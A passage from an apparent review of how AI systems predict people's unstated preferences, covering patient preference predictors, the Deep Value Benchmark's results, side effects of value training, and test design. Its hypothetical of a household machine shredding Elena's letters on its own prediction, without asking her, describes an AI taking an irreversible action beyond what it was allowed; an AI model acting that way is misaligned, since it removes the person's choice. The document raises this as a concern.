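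The tool would make the evidence easier to check, but relatives would still have to interpret it. Suppose S had written in one message that she valued her independence above everything, and in another that she believed in miracles. Both are relevant, but neither shows whether she would want the feeding tube. Marchegiani leaves this judgement to the next of kin and the clinicians, but relatives have a poor record of predicting such choices. No test has shown that a language model would weigh the passages better. Researchers could test this by giving the same passages to relatives and to a model, and comparing their predictions with the patients' answers.

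This argument applies less to systems that learn from dilemmas, because they collect relevant evidence on purpose. But critics can then ask why people shouldn't spend that time writing an advance directive instead. A directive is clearly better for treatments the person has already considered. A predictor could be useful for the others, since no directive can give clear instructions for every situation, as Shalowitz and colleagues point out. A predictor could also draft a directive for the person to correct while they still can, a suggestion Earp and colleagues welcome.

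### Healthy people and their future selves

All of these methods rely on what people wanted before they lost the ability to decide, but people may misjudge what they will want when they are ill. A healthy man who thinks life in a wheelchair would be unbearable may find it acceptable once he has adapted. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable even when their health changed, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

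If about 30% of patients later gave a different answer to the question at hand, a perfect copy of their earlier preferences would match their later ones only about 70% of the time. The same limit would apply to relatives and advance directives, so it is no reason to prefer them to a predictor. But a predictor could score very well on healthy people's answers and still be wrong about many of the same people once they were ill.

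Rid and Wendler would try to reduce these mistakes by telling survey respondents about the psychological biases that distort judgements of illness. The predictor would then estimate informed preferences rather than what people would have said without help. Those preferences may be closer to what the patients would want later, but researchers would have to choose what to tell respondents, and a vivid account of suffering or recovery could change the answers.

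Every test so far has involved people who could still state their preferences, or simulations of them. The patients in the 16 studies of relatives and the participants in the Swiss survey answered hypothetical questions, and the 12 patients in the P4-DT test could state their choices. None of these tests compared a prediction with what a patient wanted while unable to say so, because nobody can make that comparison directly.

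Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. Researchers would record their preferences shortly before the loss, compare these with predictions based only on earlier data, and ask again those who recovered. This would be closer to the real situation than a survey of healthy people. But patients who recover may differ from those who don't, and the illness may have changed what they want. For patients like S, who may never recover, researchers would have only the earlier answers.

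## Testing whether a model has learned values

People have left no record of their unspecified preferences, even if, unlike S, they can still answer questions. A tester therefore has to get an answer another way, and each way of getting one measures something slightly different from the preference itself.

Suppose a model predicts that Elena would want her private letters destroyed after her death. She has never thought about this. A tester could check how well the model predicts other answers of hers that it wasn't given, ask her about the letters now, or ask her after she has had time to learn more and think it over.

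### Substitutes for the missing answer

Holding back some of Elena's recorded answers is the cheapest method, and the test can't influence them. But it covers only the kinds of preference she expresses, and a simple formula shows how much that leaves open:

overall accuracy = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

Here *f* is the share of the machine's decisions that resemble something in her record, *a* is its accuracy on those, and *u* is its accuracy on the rest. If *f* is 40% and the model gets 90% of the held-back answers right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. Holding back more answers would give a more precise estimate of *a* but leave *u* unknown.

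A tester can roughly estimate *u* by withholding whole subjects from the model instead of random answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when the model has seen nothing Elena said about family or death, the model will probably do no better than 70% on subjects she has never raised.

Asking Elena about the letters tests a preference that her record doesn't contain. If the model's prediction is recorded before she answers, it can't have been copied from her answer. A match shows that the model predicted what she would say, though she may have had no view until she was asked. Testers could instead wait to see what she does, but a machine that acts on its predictions destroys some of that evidence. Once it has shredded the letters, Elena can no longer choose what to do with them, and she will complain only if she notices they are gone.

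An answer after reflection is the closest substitute for an informed preference. Elena might change her mind on learning that her daughter hopes to read the letters. But the tester decides which facts she hears, and in what order. To check whether the order matters, the tester can give randomly chosen groups the same facts in different orders. If the groups reach similar conclusions, the order probably matters little, but if they don't, there may be no single answer to predict. This check works only for groups, because each person can hear the facts for the first time in only one order.

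### When asking creates the answer

Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking about them produce different rankings. This is a practical problem for anyone testing a model, because the model's score may depend on which way of asking they use.

Even prices for familiar goods can depend on an irrelevant number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report six experiments in which arbitrary numbers strongly influenced people's first valuations. In one case, described in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the number came from students' Social Security numbers. Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth priced a bottle of wine at $8.64 on average, compared with $27.91 for those in the highest fifth.

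The students' later valuations were consistent with their first ones, with higher prices for things they thought were better or more plentiful. Ariely and colleagues warn that this consistency can create an illusion of stable underlying preferences. A tester who saw only one student's prices would find them orderly and might conclude that the student had always valued things that way. The order of the prices may be reasonable to predict even when the amounts aren't.

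Waiting may remove some of these effects. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision but returned to their starting point within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. An answer given during a decision is therefore a poor guide to what someone will want next month. But these shifts came from the process of deciding, so the result doesn't show that a delay would also remove the effect of an arbitrary price.

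Some benchmarks assume that people never revise a preference once they have formed it. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge making this simplification with their simulated shoppers. A high score with such shoppers can't show whether the preferences an agent helps people form would last.

A randomised experiment can measure how much asking people about their preferences changes their later choices. Suppose a tester asks a random half of a large group whether they want their letters kept, and a month later everyone in the group fills in a binding form about their papers. If 70% of those asked choose to keep their letters, compared with 55% of the others, the question changed the choices of at least 15% of those asked. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

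Given these findings, the tester should record the model's prediction before asking and keep it from the person, since it could act as an anchor, like the students' numbers. The tester should also vary the wording between people and ask again at least a week later. The tester can then see which answers depend heavily on how and when someone asked, but can't prove that a preference existed beforehand.

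### The Deep Value Benchmark

A model can also predict a person's choices correctly without learning the value behind them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. A healthcare assistant that learned only "prefers family doctors" would match every past choice, but would then steer the patient away from a specialist who explains things well.

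The benchmark deliberately creates this kind of coincidence. It pairs 11 values with 20 surface features, such as formal or informal language. Six of the values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and not harming others, and five are from Schwartz's list, such as tradition and security. Each model receives a series of choices by an imaginary user, in which one value always comes with one surface feature, and then a test question that separates the two.

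In one example, a user repeatedly chooses a legal assistant that avoids causing harm and gives frequent updates. The rejected assistant corrects past mistakes and gives updates only when necessary. The model then has to predict the user's choice between an assistant that avoids harm but gives few updates and one that corrects mistakes and gives frequent updates. If it picks the first, it has followed the value. The score is the share of such predictions:

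deep value generalization rate = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

The 12,000 questions covered eight areas, including healthcare, law and education. Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers and followed the value only 30% of the time. In a follow-up on 1,302 of the questions, Ashkinaze and colleagues tried two other prompts. In one, they told the models to reason step by step. In the other, they told the models to rely on the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences.

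| Model | Standard prompt | Reasoning first | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
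| All models | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Larger models did no better. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons between models of the same family, though the average difference was only 7 percentage points. Explicit instructions raised scores a little, but reasoning lowered them, perhaps because the models' written reasons often mentioned the surface features. Scores depended more on which value was being tested. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, and did worst on honesty and self-improvement.

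Ashkinaze and colleagues don't know why the models favoured surface features. One possibility is that these features are more noticeable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that how noticeable a feature is affects which goal a trained agent carries into new situations, and compares this with the shortcuts neural networks often learn. But those agents learned from rewards, while the benchmark's models only read examples in a prompt.

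Three checks with people support the benchmark's materials. In the first, participants read definitions of deep values and shallow preferences, then classified pairs correctly 91% of the time. This figure excludes neutral ratings and surface features that didn't make the final list. In the second, participants learned which value a user preferred and made the expected prediction about the user's choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third, participants matched options to their labels in 98% of 210 trials.

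### Whether 30% is a failure

The human participants never did the models' task, which was to work out from examples what mattered to the user. Participants in the second check were told the user's value directly, and those in the third had the labels. When Ashkinaze and colleagues gave language models these two easier tasks, the models scored 95% and 99%, slightly better than the people. The models could recognise a value in an option, so their difficulty was in deciding that the value was the reason for the user's choices.

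It isn't obvious that they should have decided this. Both explanations fit every example perfectly, so Bayesian inference leaves the odds where they started:

odds of value over feature, after the examples = odds before × 1

Giving the models more examples can't help, and it made almost no difference in the test. They followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% with either 20 or 40. The imaginary user has no further preferences that could show which prediction is right, so the best prediction depends entirely on what people usually care about when they choose an AI assistant. If 70% of them care more about how often it sends updates than about its moral priorities, then update frequency, the surface feature, is the better basis for a guess.

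Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used the same design in an earlier experiment but interpreted a score of 50% differently. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, they prompted two versions of GPT-3 with examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every positive review was about a film and every negative one about a restaurant. They then tested the models on cases where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They took a score of 50% to mean that a model had no strong bias towards either feature, and didn't treat it as a pass mark. They considered a bias useful if it matched what the user had in mind and harmful otherwise.

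On this reading, the 30% score shows that the nine models were biased towards surface features, but not that they misread anybody. Ashkinaze and colleagues partly agree, saying that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value and that differences between models may be more useful than the raw score. They reply that the models still scored only 33% when told to follow values, an instruction that removed any doubt about the aim. This result is the strongest evidence that something went wrong. Even so, the line between a value and a surface feature is sometimes debatable. For example, a lawyer's preference for frequent updates may come from feeling responsible for her clients.

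Adding one example where the value and the feature conflict would give the test a right answer. Suppose people choose according to their real reason 90% of the time. If the user follows the value in that example, the odds that the value is the real reason rise by a factor of nine, so a model that began with a probability of 30% should move to about 79%. In Si and colleagues' experiments, adding examples that separated the two features raised the models' use of the intended one by 9 to 21 percentage points on average. The benchmark also needs a human score on the original task, because the models' 30% would look much worse if people followed the value 80% of the time than if they followed it 35% of the time.

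The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025. There seem to be no published results for 2026 models, so the 30% figure may be out of date.

### How training on one value changes others

The benchmark tests what models infer from examples in a prompt. Training can have wider effects, because a model that learns to follow one value may also change how it treats values its training never mentioned. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tried to predict these side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026).

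They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and trained four open models separately on each of 49 of them, using two training methods. They then tested each trained model on all 66 values, in 11,188 scenarios where two values called for different actions. If a model follows a value in a share *a* of scenarios before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect is:

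(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the share rises, or (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls

For example, a rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, and a fall from 60% to 45% scores −0.25.

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of using the similarity between two values to predict how training a model on one affects the other. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best method, which reached 0.45, compared how activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, differed between responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it. The highest possible correlation was 0.89 because a similarity score is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than the reverse.

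A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects, but it is still useful for finding likely side effects before training. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted messages that went against those values into the models' conversations. Models were more likely to keep to their values when the six had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions was not reliably correlated with how well models kept to them (0.12).

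These results describe how models behave, not what people want. They matter for the value generalization problem because training an assistant to protect Elena's privacy may also change how much it respects her independence, whether or not the two are linked in her own values. Comparing written descriptions wouldn't reveal this. A useful next study would compare the links between values in models with those in people, such as the correlations around Schwartz's circle. If the links differed, training a model on the values people state could distort its predictions about the values they don't state.

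### How many cases a test needs

Small differences in accuracy take surprisingly large tests to detect. Suppose that predicting the most common answer is right 75% of the time and a model is really right 80% of the time. The number of independent cases needed to tell them apart is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)]² / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 560

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The calculation treats the 75% as known exactly. If the tester had to estimate both figures from separate samples, each sample would need about 1,100 cases.

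A test with several answers from each person needs more cases. If each person answers *m* questions and the correlation between the model's successes on any two of them is *r*, the tester must multiply the number of cases by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

If each person answers ten questions and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 1,060 answers from 106 people. Testing a model of Elena alone is harder, because even if she answered 100 unrelated questions and the model predicted 80 of her answers correctly, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way.

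A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model's true error rate is 1%, its chance of getting through 300 independent cases without an error is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that makes 300 correct predictions in a row could still have an error rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a household machine that makes 50 decisions a day would make a mistake about every two days. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 cases without an error.

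Another reason this kind of testing can miss rare, high-stakes outcomes is that the sample may not include any. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 560 cases has about a 95% chance of containing none. The accuracy figure would then provide no direct evidence about the decisions that matter most. Elena's records have the same gap because she has seldom or never faced such situations.

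Testers can construct dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Almost everyone wants to avoid disasters such as a house fire, so testers can safely assume the right answer and check whether the model recognises what is about to happen. This method works less well for dangers nobody has imagined. It also works less well for rare personal preferences, such as a religious objection to blood transfusions, because testers can't assume the answer and the person may never have stated the preference.

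### A test procedure

A model should predict a person's answers better than the average answer to each question does, and the tester should report how often people give the same answer when asked again. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends comparing the model with simpler baselines, such as predictions based on a simple description of the person or a few of their earlier answers. If a program given five of a person's earlier answers does as well as one given a long profile of their values, the profile adds nothing to the predictions.

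The next step is to test the model on people whose data were not used to build it, including people from other populations. This can be hard. Wang and colleagues used real answers from one survey to correct digital twins of people in another, but the second group had never answered those questions, so nobody could confirm that the correction worked for them. The tester should also build each person's profile twice, from different parts of their record, to check whether the two agree. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the AI answers they rewarded and found stable differences between people. But estimates for individuals with short histories were hard to reproduce, and personal information improved predictions only slightly on average.

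The tester should also test the model on new situations, by withholding entire topics from a person's record and then asking about them. *DVMap* (2026), a method that links people's backgrounds to their values, improved predictions about values absent from its training. But learning about one question could worsen predictions about a similarly worded one when the values behind the two followed a different logic.

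The tester should then separate cues that normally occur together, as the Deep Value Benchmark does, and include enough evidence to make one answer correct. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar idea to work out what an agent has assumed about its user. It favours follow-up requests for which competing explanations predict different choices, and disregards choices that the request dictated, such as a meat dish for someone who asked for meat.

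Once these results are in, the tester should weight the errors by the harm they would do in real use:

expected harm per decision = Σ (frequency of situation × error rate × harm of an error)

Suppose an ordinary error does 1 point of harm, an error in a dangerous situation does 100,000, and dangerous situations arise once in 10,000 decisions. Model A is wrong in 5% of ordinary situations and 1% of dangerous ones, while Model B is wrong in 2% of ordinary situations and 10% of dangerous ones. Model B is more accurate overall, at about 98% compared with 95%, but its expected harm is 1.02 points per decision, compared with 0.15 for Model A. This ranking depends on the harm scores, which people may disagree about, so the tester should also publish the unweighted errors.

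The last step is to show people the predictions about them and ask whether they are right. This can catch mistakes that would not show up in any record, but people sometimes approve of profiles that predict no better. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw what a model had inferred about them, such as a love of emotional depth, and could correct it.

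Letting people keep or delete each inference improved predictions about the dilemmas by 4.5 percentage points. Letting them adjust how strongly each inference applied to them instead improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Keeping or deleting inferences made no reliable difference for films (−0.7 points), yet participants still preferred the profile that included their corrections and rated its predictions as more accurate. A person's approval therefore can't replace the earlier steps, particularly when they helped write the profile.

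People may also object to a prediction they think is correct. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked participants to rate separately whether an inference about them was accurate, whether it felt intrusive, and whether they were comfortable with other tools using it to act on their behalf. Elena, for example, might agree that she wants her letters destroyed but still want the machine to ask before it shreds them.
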